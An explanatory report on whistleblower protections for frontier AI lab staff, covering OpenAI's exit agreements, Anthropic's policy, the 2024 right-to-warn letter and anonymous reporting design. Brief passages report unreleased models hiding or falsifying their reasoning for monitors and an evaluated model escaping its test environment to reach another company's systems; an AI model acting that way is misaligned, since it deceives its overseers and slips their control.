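# Employees' right to warn at frontier AI labs

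## Why AI staff may be unable to warn about danger

A right to warn is the freedom of an AI company's current and former employees to report concerns about the risks of its AI without punishment. They could report to the company's board, regulators, independent bodies and, in some cases, the public. The phrase comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. Both companies are frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The letter refers to "risk-related concerns", meaning worries about the dangers of a company's AI, whether or not the company has broken any law.

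### What a lab knows and outsiders do not

Before a lab releases a model, its staff test it, for instance to see how much it helps someone trying to break into a computer network. They see the scores and may also know which tests the company cut short, which safeguards failed and how managers decided to release the model. Outsiders mostly see what the lab chooses to publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) roughly measures how much 13 AI developers disclose about the making, testing and use of their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may have come from the researchers rewriting their indicators and adding secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But they also found that some developers had stopped publishing information they used to publish, and OpenAI's score dropped by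 14 points.

The labs publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often explain too little of their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well through skill or because it had trained on the questions.

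Outsiders know even less about models that a lab has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far stronger than their public ones, that these models have been difficult to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The public learned this because people close to the labs spoke anonymously to a journalist.

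Labs may keep more of their work internal in future. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants thought commercial pressure would push labs towards release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sets out what labs could reveal about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of such models, with redactions where needed. Even then, the lab would usually write the account itself. And according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. An employee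 who thinks the decision is wrong may be one of very few people in a position to object.

### What holds an employee back

A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids disclosing a company's non-public information. Technology employers often use these agreements for harmless purposes, such as preventing an engineer at a phone maker from telling a reporter what next year's handset looks like. At a frontier lab, the same wording can cover the results of a safety test. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a cautious employer may draft its agreements so broadly that they deter whistleblowers, even if it doesn't intend them to.

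A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of a company, even if it rests on public facts or opinion. A cook who has signed one cannot write online that a former employer's kitchen was filthy, even if a health inspector has publicly reported the same thing. Some of Google DeepMind's London staff have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave, according to *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Google says that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Staff want the clause removed from existing contracts too. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) quotes one of them as saying that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to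 basically intimidate people". The complaint has some force, because someone deciding whether to speak cannot know how a court would treat the clause or whether future managers will keep to the current policy.

Vested equity means shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned. If a company grants 400 shares in equal yearly parts over four years, an employee who leaves after two years has 200 vested shares. People tend to think of these as their own property. A company that can cancel them or block their sale has leverage over former employees. OpenAI's exit paperwork relied on that leverage until 2024.

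Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or a lawsuit. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) opens with the case of Catherine Coward, who had worked for eight years as a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, managers asked the staff on duty for statements. Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and her employer, MCG Health, fired her.

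A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. A railway worker who reports a breach of federal rail-safety law makes a protected disclosure, because a federal statute covers that industry. If the railway fires the worker despite this, the worker can make a legal claim for compensation or the job back, but only after being fired.

### Who can receive a warning

A reporting channel, such as a hotline to the board or a regulator's web form, is a defined route for taking a concern to a named recipient. The four possible recipients are the company's management and board, a regulator, an independent body, and the public, and they differ a good deal in what they can do.

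Management and the board can act fastest. An employee can normally tell them about confidential results without breaking an agreement, and they can postpone a release or order another test the same day. A board can also overrule the chief executive. But these may be the people whose decision the employee is questioning. In *why i left google deepmind*, a former researcher recalls warning senior managers that Google would sign a military contract. They insisted it would not. The researcher had also sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but it went to policy staff and stalled there. Google then signed, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the researcher resigned. This is one side's account, but it illustrates how an internal warning can fail without any retaliation if the recipient doesn't act on it.

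Where the law gives it the power, a regulator can demand documents, question executives and impose fines. It can also keep a trade secret confidential, which a newspaper will not do. But it may have no power over a danger that no rule addresses, and it needs people who can understand the information it receives. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that a government programme will work better if it pays and protects whistleblowers, accepts anonymous reports, advises people who are still deciding, and has enough staff and money. All 30 cases concern people who came forward, so the dataset leaves out colleagues who kept quiet.

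An independent body is an outside organisation with relevant expertise, perhaps a technical institute or a legal charity. It can review an employee's evidence, judge whether the danger is real and help decide where the report should go next, though it cannot order a lab to do anything. An employee who has seen one alarming test result and has nobody to discuss it with could find this more useful than a hotline.

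The public, including journalists, legislators, customers and investors, can put pressure on a lab that has ignored everyone else. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in response to media coverage, at a time when the law offered its staff little help. But nobody can withdraw a public disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI warns that such a disclosure may reveal trade secrets to competitors or help hostile groups copy a dangerous capability.

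An employee can also lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. Ali notes that many US state laws require a whistleblower to tell a supervisor first, while others require a report to the government.

### Dangerous but legal

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default, so an employer can dismiss someone at any time and for no reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions to that rule, but only for workers who meet their conditions. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes with such exceptions, most of which cover a particular industry or kind of wrongdoing. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, says that an employee who identifies a dangerous AI system lacks the clear protection that nuclear and aviation workers have. Government employees also have stronger protection,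 according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but private companies build most of the large models.

State law fills some of the gap, but in most states it protects workers only for reporting conduct that is illegal or that they reasonably believe is illegal. Coward's claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime. Ali compares Coward's case with that of Barbara Blackburn and Heather Esposito, two dental workers in Ohio who reported a dentist for coming to work hungover and injuring a patient. Their claim under the state's whistleblower statute also failed, because the court found that what they had reported was not a criminal offence. In *Filling the A.I. Gap*, Kiefer (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that both US and EU law leave staff unprotected when they report practices that are unsafe but not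 explicitly illegal.

Two imaginary employees of the same lab show the difference this makes. The first, an accountant, discovers that the lab, a publicly traded company, has committed securities fraud by reporting revenue it never earned. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, can take the report and investigate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects the accountant from retaliation. If the evidence includes trade secrets, a 2016 federal law gives the accountant immunity for sharing them in confidence with an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

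The Institute for Law & AI uses a hypothetical case to show the limits of California's general whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for frontier-lab staff. A safety tester finds that a new model's safeguards are easy to bypass and that it then gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but the company decides to release it anyway. The statute does not apply unless the release violates a law or regulation. Without a suspected violation to report, the tester also lacks immunity for disclosing trade secrets, and may not know which agency to call. A few states, including New York, do protect reports of serious danger, and California now has a separate AI law on catastrophic risks that might well cover this case. A tester in another state, or one worried about a smaller danger, could still have no legal protection.

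Misleading investors about a danger can be fraud. Suppose the company had falsely told investors that the model passed its safety tests. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, AI employees can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, when a company violates securities law in deploying or marketing its technology. The tester would then have a stronger claim to protection for reporting the false statement than for reporting the weapon risk.

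A situation close to the tester's arose in 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch conclude that if an employee had spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

One reason for protecting only reports of illegal conduct is that a judge can check conduct against a statute, whereas judging the danger of an AI model requires a technical forecast on which competent people disagree. Ali finds that courts worry about holding employers liable under standards too vague to guide them, but thinks judges give employers' interests too much weight. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's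 secrets by hiring its staff. It proposes protecting good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific" danger and, if trade secrets are a concern, limiting that protection to reports made to a designated government office.

### The right to warn as a condition

Some people go further and argue that a lab cannot be legitimate without the right to warn, however good its record elsewhere. A lab that justifies building frontier AI by its concern for safety asks the public to trust that it will act on that concern even when doing so is expensive. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". This is a safety commitment, a public promise by a lab about how it will test, secure, limit or disclose its AI. Some of the employees Mills interviewed feared that executives would choose profit instead. Critics reply that staff must be free to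 say when the public's trust is misplaced, because outsiders have few other ways to find out. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, cites dismissals at OpenAI as evidence of the risks of self-policing. On this view, a lab with an excellent published safety policy still fails the condition if its employees cannot safely report that it is breaking the policy. This assumes that employees would notice the breach and that enough of them would speak.

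## Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained hundreds of pages of the paperwork, so outsiders can see in detail how the arrangement worked.

### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI's employees became bound by its exit terms when they received equity, which came as units in a holding company called Aestas instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't sign, their units, including vested ones, fell to zero. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, so a new employee had little reason to worry about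 the requirement. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI decide later what else to put in it.

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees began with a letter confirming the resignation and repeating the 60-day rule. The contract that followed, titled "General Release", contained the expected promise not to sue. The employee gave up almost every kind of claim, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allows. An employee whose manager had demoted them for raising a safety problem could have signed away the right to sue over the demotion.

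The release also banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements. It covered remarks about OpenAI's officers, directors and investors as well as the company, so criticizing a large investor could have violated it. It made exceptions for court orders and for rights that cannot be waived by contract, such as workers' right to act together over their working conditions.

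Another clause required the leaver to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of these people talked. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that tried to list everyone affected, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. The list included people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or work on AI policy, some of them for governments. One reader objected that people in such jobs already avoid criticising individual labs so as not to look partisan. That is probably true of their official work, but the objection is weaker when one of them sees something bad enough to speak about.

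In return for signing, departing employees kept their vested units. An ordinary severance deal pays people new money to sign, whereas OpenAI offered them equity they already regarded as their own. Anyone who signed and later broke the agreement had to give the units back and pay damages and OpenAI's legal costs. In principle, a former employee could have lost all the equity they had earned by publishing a critical blog post ten years later.

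The Aestas rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity" and saying that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The release nevertheless required signers to declare that they were not under duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

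### Cancelling equity or blocking its sale

OpenAI could also let a former employee keep their units but prevent their sale. This was a serious threat because OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, was a private company, so its staff could not sell on the stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. The Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity, set the date and price of each offer and choose who could take part.

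Suppose a researcher leaves with units worth $1 million. If OpenAI cancels them, the researcher loses $1 million and has an obvious grievance to take to a lawyer. If OpenAI instead excludes the researcher from every tender offer, the researcher still holds units worth $1 million on paper but cannot turn them into cash. The company could then truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity.

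At least one former employee received both threats. After he refused to sign the first set of papers and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation and told him in new documents that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. When Vox asked about this tactic, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. This reply addressed people who join competitors, but OpenAI did not say what would happen to someone who refused to sign.

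The Aestas agreement also let the company remove a member if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel their units at its sole discretion. A company could plausibly apply those words to a prominent critic, even if the drafters were thinking of fraud or theft. The agreement's first page states that OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits all of humanity takes precedence over profit. A source close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put that mission first had instead set up "multiple ways to retaliate" against people who criticised the company.

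### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI generally smarter than humans. He had joined hoping the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, but he thought it never did. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

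The blogger Zvi reproduces the statement Kokotajlo published that June in *OpenAI #8*. Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose the equity after 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign. The company accepted this and they parted ways.

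By refusing to sign the exit agreement, he kept the freedom to say publicly that he no longer trusted the company, and why. He still could not disclose its confidential information, because he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement that remained in force.

In the end he did not have to make the sacrifice, because OpenAI announced in late May, before the 60 days ran out, that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, including those of people who had refused to sign. But when he made the decision in April, he had every reason to expect to lose the money. Most of the former employees whose cases Vox examined gave in to the pressure. Few employees will give warnings if they have to give up most of their savings to do so.

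Leopold Aschenbrenner also refused to sign. OpenAI had dismissed him shortly before his first equity was due to vest, and by his account it offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed. Zvi points out that this was at least a real payment, since Aschenbrenner did not yet own the equity, though it would still have bought his silence.

### What OpenAI said and changed

Vox published its first report on May 17, 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed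 it about a month earlier.

Five days after its first report, Vox published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter giving departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their units. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023, and page 51 contains the clause cancelling the units of people who did not sign a release. When Vox asked how such clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused but did not answer directly.

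Altman's signature proves that he approved the agreement, but not that he had read page 51, because chief executives sign many long contracts that lawyers have written. It also does not show whether he knew what OpenAI's staff were telling departing employees by email. If he had not read the page, he approved a power to cancel his employees' earned pay without noticing it.

In April 2025, a group of former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it included a declaration by Todor Markov, a former researcher, that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the company's exit practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his declaration is one person's evidence, which a court may not accept.

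OpenAI went further than Altman's first post. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers, writing to former employees to confirm that their vested units were safe, and releasing them from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Former employees whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them therefore still could not criticise OpenAI.

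OpenAI told some former employees that it "is releasing" them from the non-disparagement terms, and others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. A release ends the obligation, whereas a company can change its intentions, as Zvi notes. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had signed the agreement when leaving OpenAI. She wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had emailed her to say it would release her from some provisions and did not intend to enforce similar ones in other documents. But the original agreement required both sides to sign a document for any change, so she could not tell what legal effect the email had.

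One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce that the company had released them, but realised that the secrecy clause still barred them from revealing that the agreement had existed. They asked human resources for permission and got it. Others may not have thought to ask, or may not have wanted to. When the post was published, only five people had publicly reported a release.

OpenAI also did not promise in its May statement to let critics and non-signers participate in tender offers. The threat of exclusion from those offers therefore remained, despite assurances that the company would never cancel vested equity.

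### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the public learned about in July. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of a contract can therefore be enough to break the rule, even if the SEC finds no employee who withheld evidence of fraud.

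The exit release is less damning on this point than the allegation suggests. One paragraph states that nothing in the release prevents the employee from giving information to an investigation by any state or federal agency. It lists the agencies that deal with job discrimination and labour relations as examples but does not mention the SEC. OpenAI names the SEC in a similar paragraph of its arbitration agreement for job applicants, so the omission would have been easy to fix.

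Other parts of the release gave the whistleblowers a stronger case. Signers waived any money they might recover if a government agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties that their information leads to, because reporting can end a career, and a departing employee could easily have read the waiver as giving up that reward. OpenAI's lawyers might have replied that another paragraph limits the waiver to money from OpenAI itself, whereas the SEC pays its own awards. A researcher with seven days to sign would have been very unlikely to work that out. The release also defined confidential information very broadly and forbade disclosing it without the chief operating officer's written consent, while the permission to talk to agencies appeared several pages earlier.

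Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, took up the complaint. His staff spoke to OpenAI's staff twice in July and asked for records. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on August 1 to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and, if so, for copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether the company had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time. He asked for a reply by August 15.

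The second question was probably the most useful, because requests for permission would show that staff believed they needed it, whatever exceptions their contracts contained.

The complaint had no clear result when it became public. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said that the SEC had responded, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation, and the SEC did not reply to its questions. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence is weak evidence of whether it had opened one. The changes visible to former employees had come in May, after the press coverage and before the complaint.

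### Anthropic's own clauses

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, had also used non-disparagement terms. In 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing earned shares by criticising it. This is an important difference from OpenAI, because an employee who turned down Anthropic's severance offer would have lost the severance but kept their equity.

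McCandlish conceded that even this routine use had been a mistake, and said that Anthropic was removing the terms from its standard agreements. He said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if the agreement forbade it. He was careful not to deny that Anthropic had offered secret non-disparagement agreements. He added that the company would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

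Anthropic later turned the change into a safety commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause that Anthropic does offer must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Anthropic kept this commitment when it comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, though it gave up some of its older promises about limiting risk regardless of what competitors do.

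The wording still lets Anthropic ban other kinds of criticism, and people may disagree about which kind a remark belongs to. A former employee who objects to a military contract might call that a safety concern, while the company might call it a political one. Anthropic's board can also change the policy, although the company has promised to publish any new version by the day it takes effect. Someone who wants lasting protection would do better to have the same wording in their own contract.

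### Criticism and trade secrets

Most companies that use non-disparagement clauses have ordinary reasons. Suppose a furniture chain dismisses a sales manager after a quarrel and pays six months' salary to settle it. The chain doesn't want the quarrel to continue on social media, and the manager may be just as glad of a mutual clause that stops the chain from criticizing them to their next employer. Both sides benefit, and the public loses very little.

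OpenAI's release gives a similar reason, that the parties wish to settle all claims and avoid unnecessary litigation. But OpenAI used the release as a standard form, including for people who had resigned with no dispute to settle. The public also has much more at stake in an AI researcher's view of a frontier lab's safety work than in a sales manager's view of a furniture chain.

Confidentiality agreements are easier to justify than bans on criticism, since a leak can give a lab's secrets to rivals or to people who would misuse them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in June 2024 that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", even when the person means well. In the same post, which Zvi quotes, he wrote that lab leaders had long let staff worry about AI risk in public, as long as they didn't share confidential information. His argument doesn't support a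 ban on criticism, but OpenAI's exit papers had also barred departing employees from criticizing the company.

Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses restrict different statements. A former employee who praises OpenAI's training method and explains how it works reveals a secret without disparaging the company. Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost confidence in OpenAI revealed no technical information, but it is the kind of criticism the non-disparagement clause was written to prevent. A company can therefore drop the ban on criticism without exposing its technology.

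OpenAI's release agreement listed "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices" and even "philosophies" among the information that departing employees had to keep confidential. A former employee who said that a safety team had too few people to finish its tests might have been disclosing confidential information about staffing and procedures, even if OpenAI had released that person from the disparagement clause.

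Barnes thought confidentiality was the bigger obstacle. She didn't recall the risk of financial penalties ever affecting what she said about OpenAI, and had assumed that the disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later told her that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. She wrote that she and many other researchers had held back mainly because their criticisms rested on things they had seen inside a lab, and because a lab can informally make life harder for critics and their colleagues. A critic who can call a lab careless but can't describe the failed test that convinced them is easy to ignore. Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the open letter that June therefore asked for a way to report confidential evidence of danger, as well as an end to non-disparagement clauses.

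## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, also represented the former OpenAI employees pro bono, Gazetteer SF reported.

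Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones. The other five former OpenAI employees were Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. The Google DeepMind signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic.

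Kokotajlo said that the current OpenAI staff signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI insiders warn of a reckless race for dominance*, which relays a New York Times article. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working at a lab. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Nanda said that signing did not reflect any particular complaint about Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and was partly meant to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Signing evidently did not end Nanda's career there, though an employer can easily tolerate a signatory who has no complaint about it.

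The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Russell called it "quite brave and effective, particularly as it's coming from the inside", in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024).

The signatories argued that labs had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not believe that special corporate structures, such as a nonprofit board, could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. They therefore asked the labs to commit to four principles. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signatories, is the most detailed guide to these principles. Saunders describes them as "principles, not laws" and expects that any company that adopts them will have to work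 out the details.

### No agreements against risk-related criticism

Under the first principle, a company promises not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids people to criticise it over risk. It also promises not to punish risk-related criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would forbid a company from excluding critics from share sales. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not ruled out such exclusions.

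A restriction on all former employees is harder to classify. According to Zvi, CNBC found that in at least two share sales OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each but former employees only $2 million. Since the lower limit applied to former employees whether or not they had criticized OpenAI, it was not retaliation. But it meant that a former employee with a lot of shares would depend for longer on OpenAI's permission to sell.

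Saunders reads this principle as covering opinions and public facts, so it wouldn't let anyone reveal a confidential test result. It also protects only benefits an employee has already earned. A company could follow the principle's wording and still deny a critic a promotion or next year's shares, although that would be hard to reconcile with the third principle's commitment to an open culture.

### A verifiably anonymous process

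The second principle asks the company to give current and former staff a way to report concerns anonymously to its board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". Saunders wants each report to reach people inside and outside the company at the same time, so that nobody inside can bury it. In one of his examples, a report goes to every director, to an official at a regulator if the matter is within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. He contrasts this with a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and may want to keep an embarrassing problem quiet.

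The letter doesn't specify who should choose or pay for the independent organisation. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a lab's ethics board could receive reports and take them to the directors. Confidentiality would be less of a problem because the ethics board would be part of the company or under contract to it, but those ties would also make it a poor candidate for the independent organisation. Saunders has in mind a body that the company gives no incentive to downplay problems but that must still keep the company's secrets. Ideally, it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

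The letter calls for a "verifiably" anonymous process, which is more than most hotlines offer. With an ordinary hotline, the company promises not to find out who made a report, but even if the promise is sincere, the information needed to break it often still exists. If a researcher fills in a web form on a work laptop, the company's network may record the visit. A new manager, an investigator looking for a leak or a lawyer in a later court case could use that record to identify the researcher. Anyone who makes a report has to trust everyone who might have access to the record for as long as it exists.

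In a verifiably anonymous system, the company never receives this information, and its staff can check that it doesn't. For example, an outside organisation could run the form on its own servers and let experts inspect the software. Employees could then use their own computers to send reports through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The recipient would still need to know that the sender works at the lab. A cryptographic method called a ring signature can help, because it proves that someone on a list of employees signed a message without revealing who.

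*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a less technical method for checking whether companies and countries comply with AI treaties. Inspectors would secure a building, perhaps near a company's offices, and the company would have to send relevant employees there regularly for short visits. If everyone on a team goes, a visit doesn't reveal who reported something. Inspectors could limit each visitor to disclosing very little information, so that fewer secrets are lost. A company might leave its best-informed people off the list of employees it sends, so inspectors would compare the list with publications and social media and check that visitors knew what their jobs required. This would be excessive for most hotlines, but employees wouldn't have to trust a phone or computer that their employer might be monitoring.

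Even a perfect anonymous reporting system cannot prevent managers from working out who wrote a report from its contents. If only four people knew that a lab had cancelled a test, a report about the cancellation must have come from one of them or someone they told. If one of the four had objected in a meeting, managers would probably guess that this person wrote it.

Software that analyses writing style can also expose the author of an anonymous whistleblower's post, according to *StegoStylo* (2026), because people's habits of language persist even when they try to disguise them. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) reports that such software can name an author with high confidence from around 10,000 words, and few hotline reports would be nearly that long. But choosing between four colleagues is much easier than searching the whole internet, and the lab may have years of their messages for comparison.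 People who write in a distinctive style about a narrow range of subjects are also easier to identify, and safety specialists normally write about a narrow range.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that even after names are removed from a text, other details can identify the person it concerns. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds random noise, reduced the risk somewhat but made the text much less useful. Whistleblowers face a similar trade-off. Reporting only that a lab "skipped a test" protects them better than naming the test and the date, but it gives the board little to investigate. An independent organisation could help by asking the lab for the records of all its recent tests, so that the request doesn't point to one team.

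### A culture of open criticism

Under the third principle, the company would let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them, weakening the company's competitive position. Confidentiality agreements could no longer cover other non-public information, such as internal discussions, if it concerned a risk. If managers openly said in meetings that they did not care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee could reveal this, because it would not help a competitor build anything.

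Saunders also imagines a company that encourages staff to post once a month about how their safety work is going, including what has gone wrong. If the company quietly reprimands the people who post bad news, only good news will appear, and the public will be worse informed than if nobody had posted. The principle would protect an employee who used public information to write a research paper criticising the AI industry, but not one who used the monthly posts to complain about a manager over something unrelated to the company's systems.

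A commitment to a "culture" is hard to check because outsiders can count the critical posts by current employees but cannot know how many others decided not to write one. The letter also doesn't specify who decides what counts as a trade secret. A test result can show competitors how capable a model is without revealing how to build it, so a company's lawyers and safety researchers could easily disagree about whether the third principle allows anyone to publish it.

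### No retaliation after other processes have failed

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Under it, a company would agree not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Saunders takes this to cover all confidential information related to the concern, which would include trade secrets.

The signatories want staff to be free to go straight to the public as long as their company has no adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Once it has one, they accept that staff should use it first. In both cases, they want people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company can therefore make leaks less likely by building a process that works. Zvi thinks OpenAI, at least, would probably not build one unless it faced consequences for not doing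 so.

Whistleblowers in other industries have often moved from internal to external reporting in this way. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half first reported to someone outside the organisation, but over 80% made their last report to an outsider. The sample consists of well-known cases, so it probably overstates how often whistleblowers end up going outside, though Beri and Baker cite other research that found the same pattern.

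The letter doesn't define when a process is adequate or when it has failed. In an example by Saunders, a company's policy gives it 30 days to explain how it will address a concern. When it doesn't reply, the employee talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible. But a company could also reply on time and then do nothing about the concern. The employee would have to decide whether the process had failed, and would only find out afterwards whether the company agreed.

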